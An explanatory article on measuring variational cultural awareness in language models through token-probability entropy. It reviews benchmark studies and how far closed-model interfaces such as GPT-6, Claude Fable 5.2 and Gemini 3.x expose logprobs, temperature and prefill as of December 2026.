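# Measuring cultural awareness in closed AI models that withhold token probabilities

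## What is being measured, and why it calls for token probabilities

Cultural awareness, in the evaluation of language models, means taking account of differences between societies, such as what people eat for breakfast, what colours they wear to funerals and which side of the road they drive on. The term does not refer to consciousness or to whether a model recognises a test as a test. A language model is a program that continues a text one piece at a time, and chatbots run on language models with extra training in answering questions. Most tests of cultural awareness put questions to a model and mark what it writes. Some instead read the probability that the model gave to each possible answer. Anyone with the hardware can do this with a model whose parameters are free to download. The interfaces to most of the leading commercial models don't return these probabilities, so evaluators have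 only the written answers and what they can infer from them.

### Right answers about named cultures

The typical cultural benchmark is an exam with an answer key. BLEnD holds 52,600 question-and-answer pairs about everyday life in 16 countries, in 13 languages, and NormAd holds 2,600 situations of social etiquette from 75 countries, according to *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026). *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) divides cultural benchmarks into three kinds. Knowledge benchmarks consist of direct questions about a culture, value benchmarks compare a model's views with those of a population, and norm benchmarks like NormAd have the model judge whether somebody's behaviour is acceptable. Most of them still test cultural knowledge, meaning whether the model gives the right answer for a named culture.

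Researchers have criticized this format. Most cultural benchmarks report overall accuracy, and *Conceptual Cultural Index* (2026) points out that this single figure combines questions that are hard because of the culture with questions the model gets wrong out of general ignorance. Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues at Google Research object in *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (2026) that benchmarks often reduce culture to isolated data points.

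*Meta-Cultural Competence* (Saha, Pandey and Choudhury, 2025) raises the most important objection here, and better exam questions would not answer it. The paper holds that a culture arises wherever one group's way of life differs from another's, and that a group can be defined by region, religion, ethnicity, age or any combination of these. Indonesian men are one such group, and dog lovers in Albuquerque are another. A few groups are large and have produced plenty of text for a model to learn from. The rest form a long tail of very many small groups with little text each, and customs change over time even in the large groups. No test set covers the tail. A high score on BLEnD is therefore evidence about the 16 countries in BLEnD, but little evidence of how the model will do with a user from anywhere else. Since each person belongs to many groups at once, nearly everyone belongs to at least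 one that is poorly represented in the training text.

Even a model that knew the customs of every group on earth would have users who do not mention which group they belong to. This part of Saha and colleagues' argument holds even if developers keep adding cultural knowledge and the tail shrinks with every generation of models. They also call that approach short-sighted, workable for a while but unable to scale. They did not test this claim, and models have been trained on much more text since they wrote.

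They illustrate the argument with the octopus from a 2020 thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two pairs of friends, split between two islands, chat by undersea telegraph. A hyperintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns of each pair's messages without understanding them, then cuts the wire and impersonates everyone on the far island. This works until another shipwreck strands a third pair, one friend on each island, and the new arrival asks to speak to a friend whose messages the octopus has never seen. The octopus could deny that the friend is there, which amounts to refusing service. It could bluff with the old patterns, but it would soon become incoherent, like a chatbot inventing customs for a culture it has barely encountered. It could go back to listening at fixed intervals, as developers do when they retrain a model on a new cultural dataset,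 but this relies on newcomers arriving on schedule. Or it could recognize that the conversation fits no pattern it knows, keep the exchange going, and learn the new pattern from as few messages as possible.

Saha and colleagues want AI systems to notice that cultures differ and then learn about the user's. They call this meta-cultural competence, after a term from research on communication between people, and divide it into two parts. The first, variational awareness, is recognizing that an answer varies between cultures. The second is the skill of making clear what the system does not know about the user's culture and finding it out efficiently. This skill belongs to the whole product, including the way it converses. They treat variational awareness as a property of the underlying model, which developers have to build in during training, and measuring it calls for token probabilities.

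### Three answers to a question about driving

Driving is a simple example. People drive on the right in about two-thirds of the world's countries and on the left in the other third, and everyone within a country drives on the same side. Saha and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps people get to know other cultures, and put it in three scenarios.

In the first, a user asks which side people drive on in Kenya, and the chatbot answers that they drive on the left. This answer is correct wherever the user is. Most existing test sets consist mainly of questions like this.

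In the second, the user asks which side of the road people drive on without naming a country. The chatbot answers that people drive on the right. This is wrong for a user in Kenya or Japan, and the chatbot doesn't warn them that it might be.

In the third scenario, the chatbot answers the same question by saying that most drive on the right and some drive on the left. This is plainly a better answer, but it is harder to say whether it shows that the model is aware of the variation. Saha and colleagues also consider the reverse answer, that most drive on the left and some on the right. That answer is just as hedged, but it gets the proportions backwards.

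Commercial models do give flat answers to open questions, at least in a related task. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate how acceptable people in 90 societies find 150 everyday situations. They compared the estimates with a survey of more than 25,000 people. The estimated differences between societies were less than half as large as those in the survey. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States was second closest. These default ratings did not reflect actual American opinion, which ranked only between 4th and 24th among the surveyed societies in closeness to them.

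Eriksson and colleagues could not tell from written estimates why the differences were so small. The models may hold little information about particular societies, or they may hold it and fail to express it in response to the prompt. The driving question leaves the same uncertainty, which comes from how a model arrives at a written answer.

### From logits to a written answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. At every step, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into positive probabilities that add up to one. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which a model continues "So long and thanks for" using a toy vocabulary of four words. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for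 "that". After the softmax, the token probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

The software then picks one token. It can always take the most probable, so the text continues with "all" every time. More commonly, it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "all" comes up 44% of the time and "that" about 8%. It appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one. The reader sees only the chosen tokens, not the alternatives or their probabilities.

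Answering a question is the same operation. Given the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model puts a high probability on "Charles", and once "Charles" is in place, on "Darwin". An evaluator who wants to know which side of the road a model favours can stop it before it writes anything and read off the probabilities of "left" and "right". (Reasoning models complicate this, because they write out intermediate reasoning before the answer.)

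Entropy measures, as a single number, how spread out such a set of probabilities is. In bits, it is zero when one answer has all the probability, one when two answers share it equally, and two when four do. The toy example has an entropy of about 1.75 bits. The real split of countries between right-hand and left-hand traffic, two-thirds to one-third, has an entropy of 0.92 bits, while the entropy for any single country is zero.

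Now suppose two models receive the driving question with no country in it. In this invented example, model A gives "right" a probability of 0.65 and "left" 0.35, close to the true split, while model B gives "right" 0.99 and "left" 0.01. If the software takes the most probable token, both models answer "right", and an examiner who sees only the answers can't tell them apart. Yet the entropy is 0.93 bits for A and 0.08 for B. Next, add Kenya to the question, and let both models give "left" a probability of 0.98. Both now answer correctly. A's entropy falls to 0.14 bits because naming the country makes one answer much more likely than the other. B's rises slightly to the same value, since its distribution had almost no spread to begin with.

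Saha and colleagues define variational awareness as high uncertainty when a question omits the country and a sharp drop in uncertainty once the question names it, regardless of what the model writes. Their measure, the entropy drop (Δ), quantifies this change, and they tested it on a small Llama model. Both the initial uncertainty and the drop are necessary. A model that split its probability evenly between "left" and "right" for every question, including those that name Kenya, would be ignorant despite having high entropy throughout.

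So the flat answer can hide awareness, as it does in model A. A model can also give the hedged answer without having the awareness it suggests. Sentences about most countries driving on the right are common enough in encyclopedias that a model could repeat one verbatim. The hedge may also come from the system prompt, the standing instructions that providers usually place before the user's text. An instruction to mention regional differences would produce the hedge without any change in the model's parameters.

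Dev and colleagues deliberately define cultural intelligence by a system's external behaviour rather than by what happens inside the model. When a question gives no clue to the culture, they want the response itself to acknowledge the ambiguity and avoid a Western default. The hedged answer about driving meets that standard, wherever the hedge came from, and model A's flat "right" fails it, which is reasonable from the point of view of a user in Nairobi who reads that answer. The written answer is direct evidence of how a product treats its users today. It is only indirect evidence of whether the model itself registers the variation, which matters if the result is to carry over to another system prompt or another product built on the same model. Saha and colleagues leave open how a model should turn its internal awareness into text.

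### Who can see the probabilities

The two-model example works only if we can see the token probabilities. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, and *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines "open-weight" partly by an outsider's ability to run the model on any input and output the full probability distribution. Outsiders can reach a closed model only through its provider's interface, and the provider decides what the interface returns. In the strictest case, they send text and receive only text, produced by a hidden procedure that may include several models and some processing before and after them.

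A white-box measure needs a model's internal values, here logits or token probabilities, while a black-box measure needs only the written text. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to quantify a model's uncertainty, makes the same distinction and notes that black-box methods work on nearly any system, while white-box methods give finer estimates. Usage varies between papers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) counts access to sampling probabilities as "grey-box" and keeps "white-box" for full access to the system, including its weights.

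The entropy drop is a white-box measure. It assumes access to logits, which Saha and colleagues say "is not true for closed models". Their statement is slightly too broad, because a provider can keep a model's parameters private and still return token probabilities, usually as logarithms (logprobs). However, Wang and Zhang (2026) note in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* that many mainstream models are available only through interfaces that hide logits. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) report in *Pinocchio* that many closed models, including GPT models, do not return token probabilities.

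Some researchers respond by leaving closed models out. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses entropy from answer logits and keeps to open models, on the grounds that the confidence a model states in words is unreliable and that rephrasing the question many times is expensive and mixes noise from the wording with the model's own uncertainty. This is sensible for a research paper, but it doesn't help someone who has to evaluate a particular closed model, and the most capable models are closed. In the ranking that Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reproduces for 1 September 2026, the top four models were closed and the next four open. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. An entropy drop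 measured in the nearest open-weight model can't be assumed to hold even roughly for its closed rivals, because Raschka's gap is one of benchmark scores, and two models with equal scores can differ as much as A and B do on the driving question.

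## Computing the measure on an open-weight model

Saha and colleagues computed the entropy drop on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The calculation needs no special equipment. Ansari (2026) ran the same model on a Mac Mini for *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, a study of how language models pick random numbers.

### From a question to a number

The procedure has five steps.

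1. Take a question that names a country, such as "Which side do people usually keep when driving in Iran?", and delete the country.
2. Give the shortened question to the model with an instruction to answer in one word. Stop before the model writes anything, and read the logits of the possible answers, here "left" and "right". Apply the softmax to those logits alone, so that their probabilities add up to one.
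3. Compute the entropy of these probabilities.
4. Put a country back into the question and repeat steps 2 and 3. Do this for every country in the test.
5. Subtract each country's entropy from the entropy without a country, and average the differences.

The entropy of a set of probabilities p is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

and the entropy drop over n countries is

Δ = (1/n) Σ [H(no country) − H(country)]

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.3 to "left" and 0.7 to "right" when the question names no country. The entropy is 0.88 bits. When the question names Kenya, the probability of "left" rises to 0.95 and the entropy falls to 0.29 bits. When it names the USA, the probability of "right" rises to 0.99 and the entropy falls to 0.08 bits. The two drops are 0.59 and 0.80 bits, so Δ, their average, is about 0.70 bits.

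Saha and colleagues write the logarithm without a base, but their figure of 0.92 for the true worldwide split is in bits. With natural logarithms it would be 0.64.

The tokeniser may split an answer into several tokens, such as "chopsticks" into "chop", "stic" and "ks". Saha and colleagues read probabilities at a single position, so they would see only the first piece. Ansari multiplies together the probabilities of all the answer's tokens and the probability that the model stops after them. Without that last factor, a model about to write "17" would also raise the score for "1". Ansari also adds the probabilities of two spellings of every answer, with and without a space in front, because most tokenisers treat these as different tokens with very different probabilities. Scoring only one spelling gives a plausible but wrong number without raising an error.

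### Why direction counts more than size

The formula above simplifies the full definition, in which Saha and colleagues take every possible set of countries, compare the entropy for the whole set with the entropy for each of its members, and average the results. Five countries make 31 sets, and 170 countries make far too many to compute. The simplified formula compares only the extremes, a question with no country and a question with one.

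A stricter test would require the model's entropy to match the true entropy for every set of countries. Saha and colleagues reject this because, they argue, a model could pass only if it knew which country does what, which would make it a test of cultural knowledge. This is nearly right. A model that swapped left-hand and right-hand traffic for every country would also pass, but it would still have to know which countries share an answer. A model that has never learned about traffic in Bhutan should still be able to show variational awareness, so they require only that its uncertainty move in the right direction when a country is mentioned.

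Δ therefore does not measure correctness. If the model in the example gave "right" 0.95 for Kenya, the entropy would still be 0.29 bits and Δ would still be 0.70. Saha and colleagues therefore report accuracy as well. They also report the share of questions on which the entropy fell at all, which fits their definition better than Δ does because Δ also depends on the size of each change.

Drops in entropy are hard to average fairly across questions, because the maximum entropy grows with the number of possible answers. Entropy can drop by at most 1 bit on a question with two answers, but by up to 3 bits on a question with eight. An evaluator could divide each entropy by the maximum for that question before averaging.

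### What the demonstration on Llama found

The questions came from *GeoMLAMA* (Yin, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), a dataset of everyday customs. Annotators from China, India, Iran, Kenya and the United States chose topics that exist everywhere but differ between countries, such as the colour of a wedding dress, and avoided local terms such as the names of festivals. They also supplied the right answers for each country, and the researchers kept those that a majority supported in a survey with 33 responses. Each question's list of possible answers combines the right answers for all five countries with distractors. For the wedding dress, red and white are each right in at least one of the countries, and yellow, black and blue are distractors.

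Saha and colleagues used the 125 English questions, which are 25 questions each asked about five countries. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard errors, which their paper doesn't report, are the published standard deviations divided by five, the square root of the number of questions (25).

| Country | Δ | Standard deviation | Standard error | Questions where entropy fell | Accuracy |
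|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | −0.023 | 0.494 | 0.099 | 40% | 44% |
| India | −0.049 | 0.528 | 0.106 | 48% | 44% |
| Iran | −0.293 | 0.605 | 0.121 | 24% | 44% |
| Kenya | −0.114 | 0.665 | 0.133 | 40% | 48% |
| USA | 0.094 | 0.427 | 0.085 | 48% | 36% |

The model did badly on this measure. Naming the country lowered the entropy on only 50 of the 125 questions. The five Δ values average −0.077, which is indistinguishable from zero given the errors.

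Saha and colleagues conclude that the model is least aware for Iran and most aware for the USA and India. Only the claim about Iran has much support. Iran's Δ is 2.4 standard errors below zero, while those of the other four countries are within about one standard error of zero. Of the ten pairs of countries, only the USA and Iran differ by more than two standard errors (a difference of 0.39, with a standard error of 0.15), and even that difference would not be significant after a strict correction for ten comparisons. The accuracy scores also give little support for ranking the countries, since they range only from 36% to 48%, or from 9 right answers to 12.

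These errors are approximate. All five countries got the same questions, so comparing them question by question would probably be more precise than comparing the published averages. Some of the 25 questions overlap, though, so they provide fewer than 25 independent pieces of evidence. One asks whether the year comes before or after the month in a date, and another asks the same thing with the year and month swapped. One asks for the colour of rising stock prices and another for the colour of falling ones.

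Comparing countries by Δ is also a problem, because it compares only the model's confidence. The entropy without a country is the same in every row, so it cancels out when we subtract one row from another. The gap between the USA and Iran means only that the model is more certain of its answers about the USA, although it was not right more often about the USA than about Iran. Δ can still tell us something about a model's awareness that customs vary.

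A negative Δ is also ambiguous. The model might know nothing about Iran, or it might have a strong default, such as white for a bride's dress. If the word "Iran" weakens that default without putting another answer in its place, entropy rises even though the model is reacting to the country. Saha and colleagues found very little awareness of variation in questions about colours, units of measurement and food, and they read this as a strong bias towards certain cultures. This reading fits the second explanation. Some questions also have more than one right answer. GeoMLAMA accepts both rice and bread as Iran's staple food, so a model that knew this perfectly would split its probability evenly between them and keep 1 bit of entropy.

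The true values in the experiment are also rough, because Saha and colleagues computed them from only the five countries in the dataset. Two of the five drive on the left, which gives a true entropy of 0.97 bits for the driving question, compared with 0.92 for the whole world. The researchers present the experiment as an illustration, and it can't be much more than that with 25 questions and one small model.

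### Patterns across 170 countries

*Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, applies the same idea on a larger scale, covering eight models and nine areas of life, including food, religion, language, holidays and currency. The researchers asked a model the same question for each of 170 countries, read the probabilities of all possible answers each time, and compared the resulting distributions to map which countries the model treats as similar. They did not use a version of the question that names no country.

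*Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, the university where Saha and colleagues work, describes two numbers that summarize the map. Effective rank counts the distinct patterns on the map. The usual formula uses entropy. If two-thirds of countries shared one answer and the other third shared another, the effective rank would be 2^0.92, or about 1.9. The spectral gap ratio measures agreement, and is high when all countries look alike and low when each differs from the rest.

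Four combinations are possible, and each has a typical example.

| | Countries agree (high gap ratio) | Countries differ (low gap ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| Few patterns (low effective rank) | House numbers, much the same everywhere | Religion, with a few large blocs |
| Many patterns (high effective rank) | Food, with shared staples and regional clusters | Currency, different nearly everywhere |

For all eight models, food falls into the same category as currency. The researchers attribute this to models learning national dishes as separate stereotyped labels and missing the ingredients and habits that neighbouring countries share.

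The human evidence that food belongs in a separate category is weaker than it looks. The team recruited 80 people, five from each of 16 world regions, and had them rank the nine areas by how much they expected answers to vary between countries. This ranking can't show whether people see some cuisines as related, and the raters put national dishes near the country-specific end, together with currency. The claim is plausible, since Lebanese and Syrian cooking are clearly related, but it seems to come more from the framework than from the raters. *The Culture Within* (2026) offers some evidence that models hold regional information in another form. It found that countries in the same region were closer together in the internal states of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models.

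Size did not help much. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters beat its 70-billion sibling, and Google's Gemma models scored about the same at 2 and 9 billion. GPT-2, from 2019, treated all countries as alike. A model can evidently rank first on this test and still do poorly on the entropy drop, if the winning Llama is the one that Saha and colleagues tested. (MBZUAI's article does not give the version.)

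*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) applied cultural consensus theory to the World Values Survey in 10 countries. This method from anthropology, which the ICML framework also draws on, infers shared beliefs from patterns of agreement. The study found that models often showed either no coherent consensus or far too much.

The most useful part of the ICML paper is a test of whether the scores matter to users. Ten volunteers described their breakfasts, and GPT-4o used the descriptions to play users looking for a recipe. Six models recommended recipes in 1,200 conversations. An automated judge scored how well the final recipe suited the user and how much effort the model had made to understand them first. The Llama models, which had done well on the structural measure, asked better questions and gave more suitable recipes. The Gemma models did worse, despite good results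 on older tests of facts. Aya-8B, a multilingual model, improved only when the prompt told it to ask about the user's background.

On this basis, the abstract claims that the new measure predicts how well a model serves users from unfamiliar cultures better than existing measures do. That may be true, but the sample is six models, several of them from the same family, and more conversations with the same six don't enlarge it. Seven of the volunteers later rated some of the conversations without knowing which model was which. Their rankings agreed with the judge's, but they found the recipes repetitive and shallow, and even the best model was not a good recommender.

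### When the first token is not the answer

All of these results assume that the probabilities of a few words at one position reflect the answer the model would give. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may not hold. A chat model might begin with "Sure" or "People", or decline to answer, and the softmax over "left" and "right" would still return two probabilities that sum to one.

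In 2024, chat models' most probable first token often didn't match the answer they wrote. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six chat models multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. They compared the option with the most probable first token to the option the model chose in its written answer. The two differed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and in 13.3% for the largest. Refusals explained some of these mismatches, but far from all. On MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, the smallest Llama 2 scored 41.0% by its written answers and 34.9% by its first tokens. Adding a sample answer to the prompt increased the mismatch for most of the models. When the sample read "Answer: C", C was the largest Llama 2's most probable option by first token about 85% of the time.

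Those models are old now, and the two methods can agree much more closely. *The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) used survey questions on values in the Middle East and North Africa. When the models gave an answer, it matched the most probable option 92.5% of the time.

But newer models can still put little probability on the permitted replies, as Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Scoring the Wrong Question*. Their prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to reply with A, B, C or D, and then asked the model to forecast how many readers out of 100 would get it right, choosing from five numbers. They call the total probability of the first tokens of those five replies the option mass. The median option mass was below one half on all nine open-weight models, and about 3 in a quadrillion on one Qwen3 model, which was about to answer the quoted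 question instead. An evaluator who looked only at the five rescaled probabilities would have seen an ordinary distribution.

They fixed this by starting the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about". The median option mass then rose above one half on all nine models. Their prompt was unusually confusing, whereas the driving question contains no second question that a model could answer by mistake. The same fix is still easy to apply, since an evaluator can begin the reply with "People drive on the" and read the next token.

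Discarding the probability outside the two options can understate variational awareness. A model with that awareness might well start its one-word answer to the open question about driving with "Depends" or "Varies". Suppose it gives such words a probability of 0.90, "right" 0.09 and "left" 0.01. After rescaling, "right" has 0.9 and "left" 0.1, so the entropy is 0.47 bits, about half the true worldwide value. The model gets a low score even though its most likely answer was the best one available. Starting the reply with "People drive on the" would hide the hedge entirely, so it's worth recording the option mass with and without that opening. An option mass that is low for the open question and high for the question about Kenya is itself a sign of awareness.

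Guo and colleagues recommend several easy checks. Besides measuring the option mass, an evaluator should look at the most probable token and read the model's continuation of the prompt. The options must start with different tokens, since two options with the same first token get the same score. A missing space at the end of the prompt can also distort the result, because the most probable next token may then be the space.

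Low option mass is a warning sign, but the measure can still work. In another test, Guo and colleagues asked three Qwen3 models whether their own answers to trivia questions were true or false. The words "true" and "false" together had almost no probability, but comparing their probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones well. High option mass doesn't guarantee good results either. After the repair, the forecasts about readers were better than chance at distinguishing which answers would be right, but their probabilities were still slightly less accurate than a constant forecast of 50%.

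### Common words, option order and later training

Some words are likely in any context. Yin and colleagues give the example of a model that scores "knives" higher than "chopsticks" for eating in China because "knives" may be more common in its training text. They corrected for this by scoring each answer with and without the country in the question, then subtracting the second score from the first.

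Saha and colleagues call it crucial to deal with word frequency, but they did not correct for it. Subtracting the score with the country removed would not have worked, because that score is half of what Δ measures. Every answer to the open question would have its score subtracted from itself, leaving zero. All answers would then be equally likely, and every model would look as uncertain as possible. The correction would need a different baseline, such as the probability of each word when the prompt contains no question.

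Mirrored pairs of questions can reveal the fault, and GeoMLAMA contains a few. One question is which side of the road people drive on, and another is which side of the car the driver sits on. Where people drive on the right, the driver normally sits on the left. A model that gives "right" 0.7 on the first question may have learned the worldwide proportions, or it may just favour the word "right", which is common and also means "correct". If it also favours "right" on the second question, a bias toward the word is the more likely explanation.

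Option order is a problem whenever the question lists its answers. Six of the 25 questions ask whether something is "rare or common", and two ask about "before/after", always in that order. To measure the effect of order, Wang and colleagues asked the models each survey question ten times with the options shuffled, and computed the entropy of the ten choices. A model unaffected by order would score zero. With the least restrictive instructions, the smallest Llama 2 scored 1.19 when judged by its first tokens and 0.41 when judged by its written answers. Written answers varied less in five of the six models, and *Look at the Text* (2024) likewise found them more robust to changes in the question. Zahraei and colleagues found that reversing the answer labels shifted the values for single questions, so they draw no conclusions from any single question.

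An evaluator can ask each question with the options in both orders and average the probabilities. This removes the preference for a position, but a model that always picks the first option will then average out to equal probabilities for both, so the evaluator should also report the results for each order.

The last fault comes from the training that turns a raw text predictor, or base model, into a chat model. Ansari measured it by asking models for a random number between 1 and 30, where no answer is better than any other and the ideal entropy is 4.91 bits. In all 15 pairs of base model and chat model, the chat model's probabilities were more concentrated. The entropy for Llama-3.1-8B, whose chat version Saha and colleagues used, fell from 4.85 bits to 2.70 bits after this training. One small Gemma model went from a nearly even spread to choosing 17 almost every time. The favourite number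 differed between models, and the base version did not predict it. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports a similar effect in a larger model, Gemma4-31B. Its chat version put nearly all its probability on one first token when solving school maths problems, while the base version spread it more widely.

A chat model may look certain about the open driving question because of its training in conversation, regardless of what it learned about traffic. Suppose that this training multiplied every logit in the earlier example by four. When no country is named, the probability of "right" would rise from 0.7 to 0.97, and the entropy would fall from 0.88 to 0.21 bits. The entropies for Kenya and the USA would fall almost to zero. Δ would fall from 0.70 to 0.21, although the model would still rank the answers in the same order. When there are only two possible answers,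 uniform sharpening of this kind changes the size of the drop but never its sign, which is a better reason for scoring direction than the one Saha and colleagues give.

Real training is not so uniform, as the unpredictable favourite numbers show, and it could also reverse the sign. Running the measure on the base and chat versions of a model would test this. If the base version shows a clear entropy drop and the chat version shows none, the awareness was there after pre-training and later training hid or removed it.

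## Establishing what a closed model's provider will return

All the checks in the previous section need token probabilities. Whether a closed model's interface returns them can depend on the model, its version and a single setting in the request.

An evaluator also needs to know how much control the interface gives over randomness. The usual setting is temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax. At 1 the model draws from its probabilities unchanged, and near 0 it almost always writes the most probable token. The top_p and top_k settings exclude improbable tokens before the draw. Some interfaces also let the caller write the start of the model's reply, a technique called prefill that Guo and colleagues used. Visible reasoning is useful too, because a reasoning model may settle on an answer before it starts its reply.

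### Flagship models in December 2026

OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says callers must remove temperature, top_p and any request for token probabilities unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that setting, but three models below Astra do: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

Anthropic has never returned token probabilities, according to an overview of provider restrictions from the technical publisher O'Reilly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top_p and top_k. Prefill returns an error, and developers cannot turn reasoning off.

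The best evidence for Google is a forum thread, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, in which J_Kvt reported getting no token probabilities from Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 3.6 Flash through either of Google's interfaces, Vertex AI and AI Studio. J_Kvt was told in August 2026 that this was working as intended and that 3.x models no longer return them.

The table gives the position on 5 December 2026. "Test" marks a setting that an evaluator should establish by experiment.

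| Model | Token probabilities | Alternatives shown | Control over randomness | Prefill | Visible reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | No | None | No | No | Summaries |
| OpenAI GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning off | Yes | Up to 20 | Temperature, top_p | No | No reasoning to show |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | No | None | No | No | Summaries |
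| Google Gemini 3.x | No | None | Test | Test | Summaries |

Two of these rows don't cover the provider's newest model. OpenAI put a newer model at the top of its range in November 2026 (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*), and the forum reply about Gemini 3.x doesn't cover Gemini 4. Neither newer model is likely to be more open, but OpenAI has reversed itself between point releases before, so an evaluator should test both. Providers missing from the table, such as xAI, should also be tested.

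The second row matters most to evaluators because it suggests they can compute the entropy drop on a current closed model, as long as it is one of OpenAI's smaller models and its reasoning is off. The result wouldn't carry over to GPT-6 Astra, or even to the same model with its reasoning on, which is how many people will use it.

Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning complicates requests for a one-word answer. Reasoning tokens count towards the output limit, so a request with a very low limit can end before the model has written any answer. With the earlier Claude Fable 5.1, a line in the prompt such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually prevented the reasoning, but in Anthropic's own tests that line no longer worked on Fable 5.2 at medium effort or above. The model also determines when it reasons and for how long. If it reasons about the open driving question but answers the Kenya question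 straight away, the two answers come from different procedures, and part of the difference between them may have nothing to do with culture. An evaluator who can accept an older model can avoid this with Claude Opus 5, which lets callers turn reasoning off except at the highest effort levels.

### How access shrank

OpenAI's older chat models returned token probabilities. *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, includes a request to GPT-4.1 nano for 20 alternatives per token, and the poster confirms that it works. In the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer had been using probabilities to score confidence in answers but had to stop after moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini. A reply said that none of OpenAI's reasoning models had offered them, starting with the first, o1-preview. GPT-5's chat variant, which doesn't reason,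 didn't return them either.

GPT-5's temperature was also fixed. *Temperature in GPT-5 models* shows a value of 0.1 being rejected, with an error message that only the default of 1 is allowed.

GPT-5.1 returned token probabilities again when reasoning was off, although one developer noted that OpenAI hadn't announced this. Support was inconsistent in later versions. According to the GPT-6 guide, models return probabilities only when reasoning is off, but the best models don't allow reasoning to be turned off.

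Google announced token probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI in July 2025. In the announcement, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, Dong (2025) told developers that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". Callers could request between 1 and 20 alternative tokens at each step. About a year later, the newest models no longer offered the feature, though J_Kvt found that it still worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

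Anthropic had never offered token probabilities, but it removed other controls. Its interface supported prefill until the Claude 4.6 models. Claude Opus 4.7 then dropped temperature, top_p and top_k, according to OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers' models. Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, left callers almost nothing to adjust. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* specifies that temperature had to be 1.0 or absent and top_p had to be at least 0.99.

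General overviews of which providers return token probabilities go out of date quickly. O'Reilly's still says that Google returns probabilities for the top 20 tokens and that OpenAI returns none for GPT-5 models, but Google has since withdrawn them and OpenAI partly restored them with GPT-5.1. OpenAI's reference page, *Create chat completion*, describes the settings for requesting probabilities but gives only a general warning that support differs between models. A developer complained in *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models* that this reference needs to show which models accept which settings. An evaluator therefore has to send test requests to find out what a model returns.

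### Testing an interface

An evaluator can test whether a provider returns token probabilities by asking the model a question with two short answers and requesting 20 alternative tokens. The test passes only if the reply contains the numerical probabilities, because a request can return a success code without them.

*GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer thread, compares several GPT-5 versions. OpenAI's newer interface has one setting for the number of alternative tokens and another for including probabilities in the reply. With only the number set, requests to all four models surveyed succeeded but returned no probabilities. With both set, GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 gave a server error for requests of two or more. A later request of the same kind for 20 alternatives worked on GPT-5.4 but failed on GPT-5.4 mini. A server error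 is therefore weak evidence that a provider withholds probabilities as a policy. An explicit refusal is better evidence, and the thread quotes one stating that reasoning models don't support probabilities. A reply can also include an empty probabilities field, as in a sample GPT-5 reply from Microsoft.

Those GPT-5 versions did return the probability of the token the model wrote. This can be enough for a question with two answers. If the model writes "right" and the interface returns a probability of 0.65, the evaluator can repeat the request until the model writes "left" and read that probability too. This takes about three tries when "left" has a probability of 0.35, and about a hundred when it has 0.01.

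The probabilities a provider returns also need checking. A participant in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* speculated that OpenAI computed the published probabilities separately and masked some of them. This is easy to test on a model that allows a temperature of 1. If the interface gives "right" a probability of 0.65, about 65 of 100 fresh replies should begin with "right", and a count below 55 or above 75 would be a reason for suspicion.

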